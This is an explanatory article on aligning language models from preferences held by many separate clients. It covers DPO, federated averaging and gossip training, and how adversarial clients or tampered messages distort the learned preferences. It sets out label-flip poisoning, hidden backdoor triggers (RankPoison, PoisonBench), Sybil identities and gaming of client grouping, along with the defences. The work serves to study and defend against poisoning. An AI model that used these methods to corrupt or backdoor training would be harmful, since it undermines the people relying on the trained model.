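# Protecting learned human preferences from adversarial clients and corrupted messages in decentralised alignment

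## How a model learns preferences from many separate participants

Decentralised alignment trains a language model to give the answers people prefer when data about their preferences is spread among many separate holders, such as hospitals, companies or phone owners. In the usual, centralised method, a developer hires raters to compare answers, collects the comparisons in one place and trains the model on them. In decentralised alignment, the comparisons stay where people made them. Each participant, called a *client*, holds its own data and exchanges ratings, model changes or sample answers derived from it.

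An adversarial client deliberately sends false material. Communication integrity fails when a message arrives altered, late, or in different versions for different recipients. Either fault can teach the model to prefer answers that the honest participants would reject. The extent of the damage depends on what the clients send and how the recipients combine it.

### From one comparison to a trained model

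Take one prompt $x$ and two answers to it. A rater prefers the answer $y_w$ and rejects the answer $y_l$. To turn this into training, researchers assume that every answer has a hidden numerical quality, its reward $r$, and that the rater's choice depends on the gap between two rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, gives the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$:

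$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A gap of 1 raises the chance for the higher-reward response to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding ten to both rewards changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap. For the same reason, scores from different clients' models can't be compared directly.

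A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for an answer. Training adjusts it to assign high probability to the choices raters made, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model itself to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, minus a penalty, scaled by a constant $\beta$, for drifting away from a fixed starting copy called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from.

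Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from a known result: the policy that best solves the penalised problem is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled by a factor $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

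The factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that the model being trained (with parameters $\theta$) gives to answer $y$, divided by the probability that the reference policy gives to it. What remains is the margin $h$ by which the trained model favours the preferred answer relative to the reference:

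$$h = \beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(h)]$$

This loss is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Its gradient shows what each comparison does to the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-h)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

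A DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight $\sigma(-h)$, where $h$ is the margin by which the model already favours the preferred answer. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 3 gets a weight of about 0.05, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin gets about 0.95. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) gives the weight as $\sigma(h)$, which would give the most weight to pairs the model has already learned. However, the paper also says that the weight fades once the model separates the two answers, which fits $\sigma(-h)$. This weighting matters for security because, once a model has learned an honest ordering, it ranks a comparison with the two answers swapped wrongly by a wide margin, so DPO gives that comparison nearly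 full weight.

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) disputes this, arguing that DPO drops a constraint and so admits every RLHF solution plus others, and that it can perform badly when the comparisons cover little of what the model itself writes. RLHF is less affected because it scores new answers from the model during training. A federated experiment described below shows the same weakness in DPO.

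### Training without pooling the data

Federated learning keeps each client's data in place and has a server combine the results of local training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term and the standard rule, FedAvg. Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model to a random set $S_t$ of clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data for a while and returns it. The server then takes an average weighted by $n_k$, the number of examples that client $k$ holds:

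$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{m \in S_t} n_m}\, \theta_k^{t+1}$$

Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 comparisons get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The server never sees the data, so it must also trust the clients' reported counts unless it has some outside way to check them.

McMahan and colleagues tested parameter averaging on two small digit-recognition neural networks. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random values, but it beat both networks when they had started from the same values and then trained on different data. FedAvg gives clients the same starting values by sending every selected client the same model at the start of each round, so the method depends on every client receiving the same broadcast. McMahan and colleagues noted that clients may never answer or may return corrupted updates, but they treated this problem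 as beyond the scope of their work.

Sending a whole language model back and forth is expensive, and most federated work on such models relies on LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and learn only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The rank $r$ is small. For a square matrix with $d = 12{,}288$, the width of GPT-3, a rank-4 correction has about 98,000 numbers, while the full matrix has 151 million. Hu and colleagues adapted two of the matrix types in GPT-3 this way and cut the saved file from 350 GB to 35 MB. The client sends this small set of weights, called the LoRA adapter. The savings vary a good deal with the rank and the choice of matrices. For a model of 7 billion parameters, Jiang and colleagues give a 2,000-fold reduction in one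 passage, but in another they give an adapter of 168 million parameters at the same rank, which is a reduction of about 42-fold. If a server averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, multiplying the two averages does not give the average of the products $BA$, so the combined correction differs somewhat from the mean of what the clients learned.

With these parts, preference training can take three shapes.

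In the first approach, a server averages the clients' updates. In federated DPO (FedDPO), each client trains for some steps using the DPO loss on its own comparisons, then uploads the result for FedAvg. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a variant in which the clients share and average the base model but each keeps a private adapter for its own tastes, on the ground that an intensive-care doctor and someone rating restaurant tips should not end up with one averaged policy.

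Gossip does without the server. Each node $i$ averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network and takes a step on its own loss:

$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j} W_{ij}\, \theta_j^{t} - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^i_{\text{DPO}}(\theta_i^{t})$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $W_{ij}$ is the weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$'s model. On a ring, a node might give half the weight to its own model and a quarter to each neighbour's. A preference learned at one node then takes several steps to reach the whole network. A densely connected network reaches agreement sooner than a sparse one but sends more messages. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) analyses both gossip and the server arrangement. In the paper, the server weights clients by the size of their data, while gossip weights all nodes equally, so a node with ten comparisons counts as much as one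 with ten thousand. The convergence proofs cover a simplified policy rather than a full neural network, and they assume that gradients are unbiased and that clients differ from one another by no more than a fixed amount. A Byzantine client, which can behave arbitrarily, may violate either assumption, so the guarantees do not extend to it. Under gossip, the nodes' reference policies can also drift apart, so that nodes with the same model are optimising different rewards.

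Nodes can also exchange sample answers instead of parameters. Amico, Passamani Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, built such a system at the company Gensyn. Each node trains its own model and broadcasts some of its questions, with its model's attempts at them, in plain text. A recipient picks some of these, mixes them with its own model's attempts, scores everything with its own reward model and updates its model. The models can have different architectures, which isn't possible when nodes average parameters. But the tasks were puzzles that a program can check, and nodes sent the correct solution with each question, whereas human preferences have no such solution to send. Later work has looked at how much an answer from another node influences the model that learns from it. In the simplest scheme in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous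 Language Models* (2026), the learner grades each answer relative to the whole mixed pool, so other nodes' answers also affect the grades its own answers receive.

### What a recipient can check

Clients can send the preference signal, meaning information about which answers people prefer, as raw labels, updates, answers or an entire reward model. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the last approach for models that answer questions about images. Clients train reward models of different designs and upload them, and every client downloads the full set. A small network called a router, trained with FedAvg, learns how much weight to give each reward model on a given input. The design assumes an honest server. A client could also keep its reward model local and return only scores for the answers it receives.

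These forms differ in how much a suspicious recipient can find out:

| What the client sends | What the recipient can check | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| A label: answer A beats answer B | Both answers, if they come with the label; whether other raters of the same pair agree | Whether the rater meant it |
| A local reward model | Its scores on any test pair the recipient chooses | The comparisons behind it; its scores on prompts nobody tries |
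| Reward scores | Their range; their consistency when the same answer comes round again | The person or model that produced them |
| A model update | Its size and direction; its effect on a test set | The comparisons that produced it |
| Sample answers | The full text, scored with the recipient's own reward model | The answers the sender held back |

None of these checks can show whether a preference is sincere. A server can test whether an update makes the model worse at arithmetic, because arithmetic has right answers. If an update makes the model blunter or more willing to discuss drug doses, the server can measure the change, but other evidence is needed to determine whether the client's users wanted it.

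Checking updates also conflicts with secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that protects clients' privacy by revealing only the combined result to the server. Because the server never sees an individual contribution, it cannot inspect what an adversarial client sends.

### A worked system: FedBis and FedBiscuit

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, built two related systems that use most of these parts. In the simpler one, FedBis, the clients jointly train a *binary selector* instead of the final language model. The selector is itself a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and outputs "A" or "B". They chose it over a reward model because it needs less memory on the client's device. Each client stores every comparison in both orders so that the selector cannot learn to favour a position. The server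 combines the selectors by FedAvg over many rounds. It then takes its own prompts and has the language model write several answers to each. The finished selector labels every pair, and the server runs DPO on the result, so the clients' preferences reach the language model only through these labels.

FedBiscuit trains several selectors, always an odd number. After a warm-up, the server periodically sends every selector to every client. Each client measures how well each selector predicts its held-out comparisons and reports the losses. The server then assigns each client to the selector that fits it best, but caps group sizes so that they differ by at most one client. Clients with similar preferences therefore train a selector together, and the server labels new pairs by a majority vote of the selectors. Wu and colleagues wanted to reduce conflict between clients whose updates are averaged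 together, and to make it harder for the language model to exploit the quirks of a single selector.

The experiments used clients simulated from public data. For summarising Reddit posts, 92,858 human comparisons were split among 53 clients, one per original rater. The split was very uneven, with 12,985 comparisons for one client and only one for another. Under standard FedAvg, which weights clients by data size, the largest client would have about 14% of the total weight. For question answering, 260,814 comparisons inferred from Reddit votes were split among 200 clients with different mixes of topics. Training ran for 500 rounds with five or ten clients in each. AI judges scored the results. The summarisation score is how often the judge preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. The question-answering score is how often the model beat GPT-4, after a correction for length.

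| Win rate, % | Gemma-2B, summaries | LLaMA-2-7B, summaries | Gemma-2B, questions | LLaMA-2-7B, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 67.27 | 76.79 | 2.40 | 4.80 |
| FedDPO | 49.03 | 77.02 | 3.28 | 4.98 |
| FedBis | 77.34 | 86.22 | 4.58 | 5.25 |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors | 83.81 | 91.32 | 4.03 | 5.63 |

The last two rows use selectors built on Gemma-2B and, for the questions, the prompt set that worked best. Using a selector clearly beats running DPO directly on the clients' comparisons, at least for summaries. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of DPO described earlier: the clients compared text unlike what the model writes, whereas the selector labels the model's own answers.

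Whether grouping the clients helps is much less clear. With a selector built on the smaller Qwen-2-0.5B, FedBis scored 86.69% on Gemma's summaries and FedBiscuit 78.45%. Wu and colleagues point out that the raters of the summaries had met regularly to agree on standards, so there was little disagreement for grouping to resolve. On the questions, where tastes should differ more, FedBiscuit led by 0.38 points with LLaMA-2 but trailed with Gemma. That lead is barely larger than the margin of error reported for either score (0.34 and 0.32). The scores come from the best checkpoint saved during training, so they are slightly inflated.

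All clients in these experiments were honest, but dishonest ones could exploit the design. The server groups clients by the losses they report, so a client could choose its group by misreporting its losses. With three selectors, an attacker who controls two could decide every label.

### The case for decentralising, and the case against

Jiang and colleagues make the fullest argument for keeping preference data distributed, starting with privacy law. A clinician's rating of a diagnostic answer may contain details from a patient's record, and a lawyer's rating may contain privileged advice. European data protection law restricts collecting more data than a stated purpose requires and reusing it for another purpose. American health privacy law covers ratings made in care. Jiang and colleagues grant that a central pipeline can still comply, depending on consent, contracts and the removal of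 identifying details. Given that concession, their description of distributed training as "architecturally compliant" is too strong, because updates can also contain personal information. McMahan and colleagues noted that, for a simple word-count model, the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words a user typed. Lu and colleagues share reward models partly because other clients' data could be reconstructed from shared parameters.

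Another reason to learn from separate participants is wider representation. Central annotation relies on raters whom a company can recruit, check and pay, and English-speaking, Western and richer people are over-represented among them. In a decentralised system, a rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh could contribute without giving up its data. But FedAvg weights participants by how many comparisons they provide, so a small clinic's preferences can have as little influence on the average as they would in a central dataset.

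The argument from scale is that every new client brings both data and computing power, while the cost and organisation of central annotation grow faster than the work itself. Jiang and his co-authors add a security claim that poisoned data at a central developer corrupts everything downstream, whereas an adversarial client in a distributed system affects only its own contribution. This holds only if the combining rule limits what one contribution can do, and they do rely on such rules at that point. The claim is false under plain averaging, where a client with a weight of 1% can move the average by a chosen amount by sending a change a hundred times as large.

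One objection to decentralisation, which Jiang and his co-authors concede, is that a central pipeline is easier to audit. A developer with all the comparisons in one place can reread a suspicious label, ask a second rater, delete the item and train again. A server that receives only updates can do none of this directly, and in a gossip network nobody sees all the messages. Removing the server also weakens accountability. A server operator can expel a client, keep records and answer to a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires an identifiable deployer, which a network of anonymous nodes may not have. Jiang and his co-authors reply that nodes can be known institutions under contract, that cryptographic logs can record who sent what, and that a few auditing nodes can watch the rest. They recommend "accountable near-decentralized systems" as the practical target, which would restore a fair part of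 the central control they set out to remove.

Their own trial suggests that distributed training also reduces quality, though the trial was tiny, with a model of 16 million parameters, 120 comparisons and five simulated clients. DPO loss starts at 0.69, when the model is still identical to its reference. Pooled training lowered the loss to about 0.42, and the best distributed method lowered it to about 0.55.

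## How adversarial clients distort the learned preference

Some adversarial clients only want to make the model worse, while others want it to behave in a particular way, such as praising a brand. An attacker can also plant a *backdoor*, which makes the model show the unwanted behaviour only when someone types a trigger phrase. Ordinary quality tests reveal general damage but can miss a backdoor, because testers who don't know the trigger have no reason to type it.

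An attacker's options depend on what it controls. A hired rater controls only the labels, because someone else supplies the prompts and answers. A client that supplies whole comparisons also controls the text, so it can insert a trigger phrase or, in ordinary fine-tuning, supply answers that comply with harmful requests. A federated client also controls its update, so it can send numbers that no set of labels would produce.

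Any claim about attacks or defences must also specify the attacker's budget, the most false material the attacker can contribute. Researchers state it as a share of the labels, a number of clients or a limit on the size of an update. Counting clients is risky when identities are easy to create, because one attacker can register many times (a *Sybil attack*). Under FedAvg, splitting 1,000 comparisons among ten false identities leaves their total weight unchanged, but the server is more likely to pick at least one of them in a given round, and any limit per client allows the attacker ten times as much in total. In a gossip network that weights all nodes equally, ten identities have ten times the weight of one.

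A careless client also sends wrong labels, but its errors don't all push the model in the same direction. A client that misreports to pull the model towards its own tastes falls between a careless client and an adversarial one, because it may not intend to harm the model. A simple vote shows how much the direction of the errors matters.

### How many false votes it takes

Suppose that many clients vote on the same two answers, one safe and one unsafe. A share $p$ of the honest clients prefers the safe answer. A fraction $f$ of all the clients is adversarial and always votes for the unsafe one. The safe answer then receives a share $q = p(1-f)$ of the votes, and it loses its majority when

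$$f > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

Attackers need a smaller share of the votes to overturn a preference when honest clients are more closely divided on it. If 80% of honest clients prefer the safe answer, attackers need more than 37.5% of the votes, but if only 55% do, they need just over 9.1%.

Clients who click at random can bring the result closer to a tie but can't reverse it. If 20% of the clients click at random and 55% of the rest prefer the safe answer, the safe answer gets 54% of the votes. If the same 20% are adversarial and all vote against the safe answer, it gets 44% and loses.

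An attacker who can choose which existing labels to change needs even fewer, because they can pick only votes for the safe answer. They need to change a share $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ of the labels, which is 30% in the first case and 5% in the second.

A reward model that fits the votes exactly learns a gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ between the two answers, the log-odds of a vote for the safe one. The gap shrinks with every false vote, long before its sign changes:

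| Honest support for the safe answer | No attackers | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Majority flips above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.23 | 1.77 | 1.15 | 0.69 | 47.4% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.15 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 37.5% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.24 | −0.47 | 9.1% |

Attackers can change what the model writes by shrinking the reward gap between the safe and unsafe answers, even if the safe answer still wins the vote. Ideal training with RLHF or DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of the safe answer by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and 80% of honest votes for the safe answer, that factor is about a million without attackers, 12,600 when attackers hold 10% of the votes and 11 when they hold 30%. If the reference policy favoured the unsafe answer by 100 to 1, the model trained with 30% attackers would still favour it by about 9 to 1.

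The calculation treats each pair of answers separately, whereas a real model carries what it learns from one prompt to another. It also takes $f$ as the attackers' share of the votes on one question, which can be far larger than their share of the whole dataset. For example, a client might supply 100 of 10,000 comparisons, all on a topic where honest clients supplied 200. It then holds a third of the votes on that topic, which is enough to overturn any preference supported by less than 75% of the honest votes.

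Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use the same log-odds as part of a defence. They assume that up to a share $\rho$ of the labels may be wrong and train against the worst case. If the model favours the answer labelled as preferred by a margin $h$, the loss for that pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma(h) + \rho\,\max(h, 0)$$

The second term is the extra expected loss if the label is false. Under ordinary DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss on a pair with a single recorded label. Here the best margin is $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, about 2.2 when $\rho = 0.1$. Once $\rho$ reaches one half, the best margin is zero and the model learns nothing from the label.

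To test the method, Jian and Yang swapped the preferred and rejected answers in part of the training data for a language model with about a billion parameters, then measured its accuracy on clean comparisons. When they chose the pairs at random, the most accurate method was rDPO, an earlier variant that corrects the loss for a known rate of random errors. They also tried swapping the answers in the pairs that a reward model scored furthest apart. At low rates of this attack, Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly, did well. At higher rates, TPO beat every other method tested. All the methods lost accuracy as the share of swapped pairs grew.

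### What one swapped label does to DPO

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, make the effect of a single swap exact for a simplified kind of model. In a *log-linear policy*, a fixed encoder turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, $\psi(x,y)$, and training adjusts only one list of weights, $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\psi(x,y)^\top \theta\big), \qquad v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$$

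The vector $v$ is the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer. With the honest label, the pair contributes $-\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,v$ to the DPO gradient. Swapping the answers reverses both $v$ and the margin $h$, so the contribution becomes $+\beta\,\sigma(h)\,v$. Because $\sigma(h) + \sigma(-h) = 1$, the change is

$$\beta\,\sigma(h)\,v + \beta\,\sigma(-h)\,v = \beta v$$

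Swapping the preference label on a pair shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training, whatever the model parameters $\theta$. The swap removes an honest gradient term and adds a false one in the opposite direction, and the weights of the two terms always add up to 1. When the model is undecided about the pair, both weights are 0.5. When it favours the honest choice by a margin of 3, they are about 0.05 and 0.95.

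An attacker can use this to work out in advance which swaps would add up to a push in the direction it wants. A defender can use it to work out how much harm each pair could do, even from data the attacker has already altered, because a swap reverses $v$ but leaves its length unchanged.

### Trimming the pairs that could do most harm

Yang and colleagues give every pair an *impact score*, $s_i = \beta\lVert v_i \rVert$, the size of the shift that swapping its label would cause. If two answers have nearly identical features, the pair scores close to zero and a swap hardly matters. Their first method, Trim-K Robust-DPO, takes an upper limit $K$ on the number of swapped labels, deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores without trying to identify which labels are false, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest.

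Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but reduces the weight of the $K$ highest-scoring pairs. The pair ranked $r$ gets weight $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights fall. In the main experiment, with $K = 48{,}000$ and $\tau = 20{,}000$, the highest-scoring pair keeps 9% of its weight, while a pair just inside the cutoff keeps almost all of it.

Deleting data distorts training even when every label is honest. Yang and colleagues therefore split the error into a clean bias, caused by the defence itself, and the effect of the swaps that survive it. Let $F$ be the DPO loss on all $N$ pairs with honest labels, $\tilde F$ the loss that Trim-K minimises on the attacked data, and $s_{(j)}$ the $j$-th largest score. For any set of at most $K$ swaps,

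$$\lVert \nabla \tilde F - \nabla F \rVert \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)} + K s_{(K+1)}\Big)}_{\text{clean bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{K}{N-K}\, s_{(K+1)}}_{\text{surviving attack}}$$

The surviving attack depends on the largest score left after trimming, which may be much lower than the largest in the data. But this bound does not justify preferring Trim-K to ordinary DPO. Each swap shifts the gradient by $\beta v$, so $K$ swaps can move the gradient of undefended DPO by at most $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \le K} s_{(j)}$, and the Trim-K bound already includes that whole sum. Trimming helps only if the actual clean bias is well below its limit, which happens when the remaining pairs contain roughly the same preference information as the deleted ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not rank the methods.

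The gradient error divided by the curvature of the loss bounds how far the trained weights can move. The curvature measures how strongly training pulls the weights back towards the optimum, and it can be very small, which makes the bound loose. The proposed remedy is a penalty on the distance between the model and the reference policy. This limits the attacker's influence, but it also limits how much the model learns from honest labels.

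The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit. Yang and colleagues swapped the labels on 48,000 of them, or 30%, which they describe as a severe stress test. They chose the pairs at random, by highest impact score, or with a targeted attack meant to drive the model in the opposite direction from honest training. The results measure each model's divergence from the one DPO would have learned from clean labels, not the quality of its answers. A divergence of zero means the two models assign the same probabilities to the test answers.

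| Divergence from clean DPO | No attack | Random swaps | Highest-impact swaps | Targeted swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
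| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

False labels did seven times as much damage to ordinary DPO when an attacker chose them as when the same number occurred at random. The rDPO correction was the best defence against random errors, but under the targeted attack it left the model nearly four times as far from the clean policy as using no defence. rDPO assumes that errors are independent of the content, which is false when an attacker targets them.

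Trim-K almost cancelled the attack on the highest-impact pairs because it deleted exactly the pairs that the attacker had swapped. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than ordinary DPO. It deleted only 42% of the swapped pairs, and it also deleted many honest pairs that would have counteracted the remaining false labels.

Adding the penalty fixed this. The penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it only slightly further, to 0.118. WDPO, a method designed for changes in the data between training and use, scored lower still. But it scored about 0.1 in every column, including the one with no attack, which suggests that the labels, true or false, had little influence on it.

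Smaller tests, all using the targeted attack, showed a similar pattern on 6,000 comparisons each from SHP, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness) and UltraFeedback (a set of scored answers). These tests measured divergence over two answers per prompt instead of a hundred, so the numbers aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | DPO, 5% swapped | Trim-K with penalty, 5% | DPO, 30% swapped | DPO with penalty, 30% | Trim-K with penalty, 30% |
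|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

When the attacker swapped 5% of the labels, the defence at least doubled the divergence on every dataset. It helped only against large attacks, and the defender doesn't know in advance how large the attack will be.

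The guarantee holds only if $K$ is at least the true number of swaps, but setting $K$ too high wastes honest data. On clean SHP data, wrongly assuming 48,000 swaps produced a divergence of 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. Yang and colleagues also chose $K$ by comparison with a model trained on clean labels, which a real defender would not have. Even then, fewer than half of the chosen values were at least as large as the actual number of swaps.

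Setting $K$ is harder still when clients hold very different amounts of data. In the Reddit summarisation data used to test FedBis, one rater supplied 14% of the comparisons. To guard against that rater turning adversarial, a server would have to delete at least 14% of the data, whether or not the rater was honest. Applying Trim-K across clients also requires access to the features of every pair. A federated server that receives only updates cannot rank the pairs, and an adversarial client has no reason to trim its own data.

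The theory covers only log-linear policies. In a full neural network, the shift caused by swapping a label changes as the model learns, so a score computed at the start may become wrong. Yang and colleagues tried a very small neural network on top of a frozen encoder. With 30% of the labels swapped, Trim-K with the penalty reached a divergence of 0.115, compared with 0.213 for ordinary DPO and 0.141 for DPO with the penalty. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered Trim-K's divergence to about 0.106. None of their experiments trained a whole language model.

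### RankPoison and PoisonBench

Earlier work had attacked whole language models. In 2023, Wang, Wu and colleagues introduced RankPoison in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. In this attack, raters can change labels but cannot write text. The goal was to make the model give longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by the token (a word or part of a word). The researchers swapped 5% of the safety labels in a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on the result and used it to train LLaMA-7B with RLHF.

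The attacked model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73.10% of the test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 tokens to 86. A simpler attack, which picked randomly from pairs whose rejected answer was longer, reached 57.09%. RankPoison did better by swapping the labels on pairs whose lengths differed most but whose answers a clean reward model scored almost equally. Such swaps look like ordinary disagreement, and they barely reduced the reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones, which fell from 69.92% to 68.95%. A server that checked only this accuracy could easily miss the attack.

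The language model itself did become less safe, with its share of harmful answers rising from 7.41% to 9.90%. Wang and colleagues also tried the attack without requiring the two answers to score almost equally, a requirement that helps hide it. The attack became stronger but more visible: 82.41% of answers were longer, and 16.67% were harmful.

Another attack used a backdoor to make answers longer when a question began with "How". The attacked model gave longer answers to 70.15% of these questions, but also to 54.37% of the others, so the effect spread well beyond the trigger. The reward model's safety accuracy fell from about 71% to 60% on "How" questions and hardly changed on the others. A tester who happened to check "How" questions separately would have seen the problem.

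The RankPoison attack needed at least 3% of the labels to be swapped, and had no effect when Wang and colleagues swapped 1%. It also relied on a clean reward model to choose which pairs to swap, and they admit that a real attacker would find such a model hard to obtain.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker more power and compared 21 models trained with DPO. In one attack, a language model rewrote preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and the prompts ended with an ordinary sentence that served as the trigger. These altered comparisons made up 3% of the HH-RLHF data. Fu and colleagues measured how much more often each model mentioned the chosen subject when the trigger was present.

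| Model | Average rise in mentions, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.52 |
| Llama-2-7B | 66.87 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 81.90 |

Larger models were not reliably safer. Llama-2-13B resisted far better than Llama-2-7B, but Qwen-1.5-14B was the weakest of these five. Llama-2-7B mentioned Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4 points more often, so testing only one subject could give a badly wrong estimate of a model's resistance. Without the trigger, nearly all the models mentioned the subjects about as often as clean models did, which would make the backdoor hard to find through ordinary use. The effect also occurred with triggers that had not appeared in the poisoned data.

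Both studies tampered with a pooled dataset, as did Yang and colleagues, and Jian and Yang. None of them had separate clients sending updates, so their percentages refer to shares of comparisons and do not show how many adversarial clients a federated system can tolerate.

### Does the share of false data matter, or the number of examples?

Adding honest clients makes an attack harder if its success depends on the share of examples that are false, but gives little protection if a fixed number of false examples is enough. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported evidence for a fixed number in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. About 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish when triggered. This worked in models with between 600 million and 13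 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

That result probably doesn't carry over to attacks on ordinary preferences. When honest clients vote on the same question, their votes offset the false ones, so the attacker needs a certain share of the votes to succeed. In the log-linear model, too, each swap shifts the average gradient by $\beta v/N$, so its effect shrinks as the number of comparisons $N$ grows.

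A backdoor with a rare trigger might need only a small, fixed number of malicious comparisons, however many honest clients there are, provided the attacker can write the prompts. If no honest client uses the trigger phrase, the attacker supplies every comparison that contains it. A rater who only labels other people's text can't add the trigger to prompts, and a common trigger such as "How" also appears in many honest comparisons.

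The preference experiments don't show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned labels or on their number. Wang and colleagues varied the share of swapped labels within one dataset, so the share and the number rose together. Their 3% threshold comes to roughly 10,000 labels if it applies to all 330,000 comparisons, but the same attack on a dataset ten times as large might need 10,000 labels or 100,000. Fu and colleagues found a log-linear relation between the poisoned share and the strength of the attack, which doesn't separate the two explanations either. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while adding honest ones, once for a rare trigger and once for a preference on which honest clients disagree.

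## What communication integrity guarantees and what it does not

All the attacks described so far need a dishonest participant who supplies false labels, text or updates. But someone who can interfere with the messages between participants can also change what a model learns, even when every client is honest. Communication integrity protects against this. It consists of five properties, and common tools such as digital signatures provide only some of them.

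### Five properties

| Property | Example of a failure | Effect on the learned preference |
|---|---|---|
| Known sender | An outsider sends an update in the name of the Reddit rater who supplied 14% of the summary comparisons | The outsider gets that rater's 14% of the weight |
| Unaltered content | Someone on the network changes a label from "A" to "B" | The DPO gradient shifts by $\beta v$, as with any swapped label |
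| Same content for every recipient | A node reports a reward gap of +1 to one neighbour and −1 to another | The neighbours may train towards opposite answers |
| Delivery | The network loses the messages from one community | That community's preferences vanish from the average |
| Freshness | An attacker resends a client's old update | The old update partly reverses a later correction |

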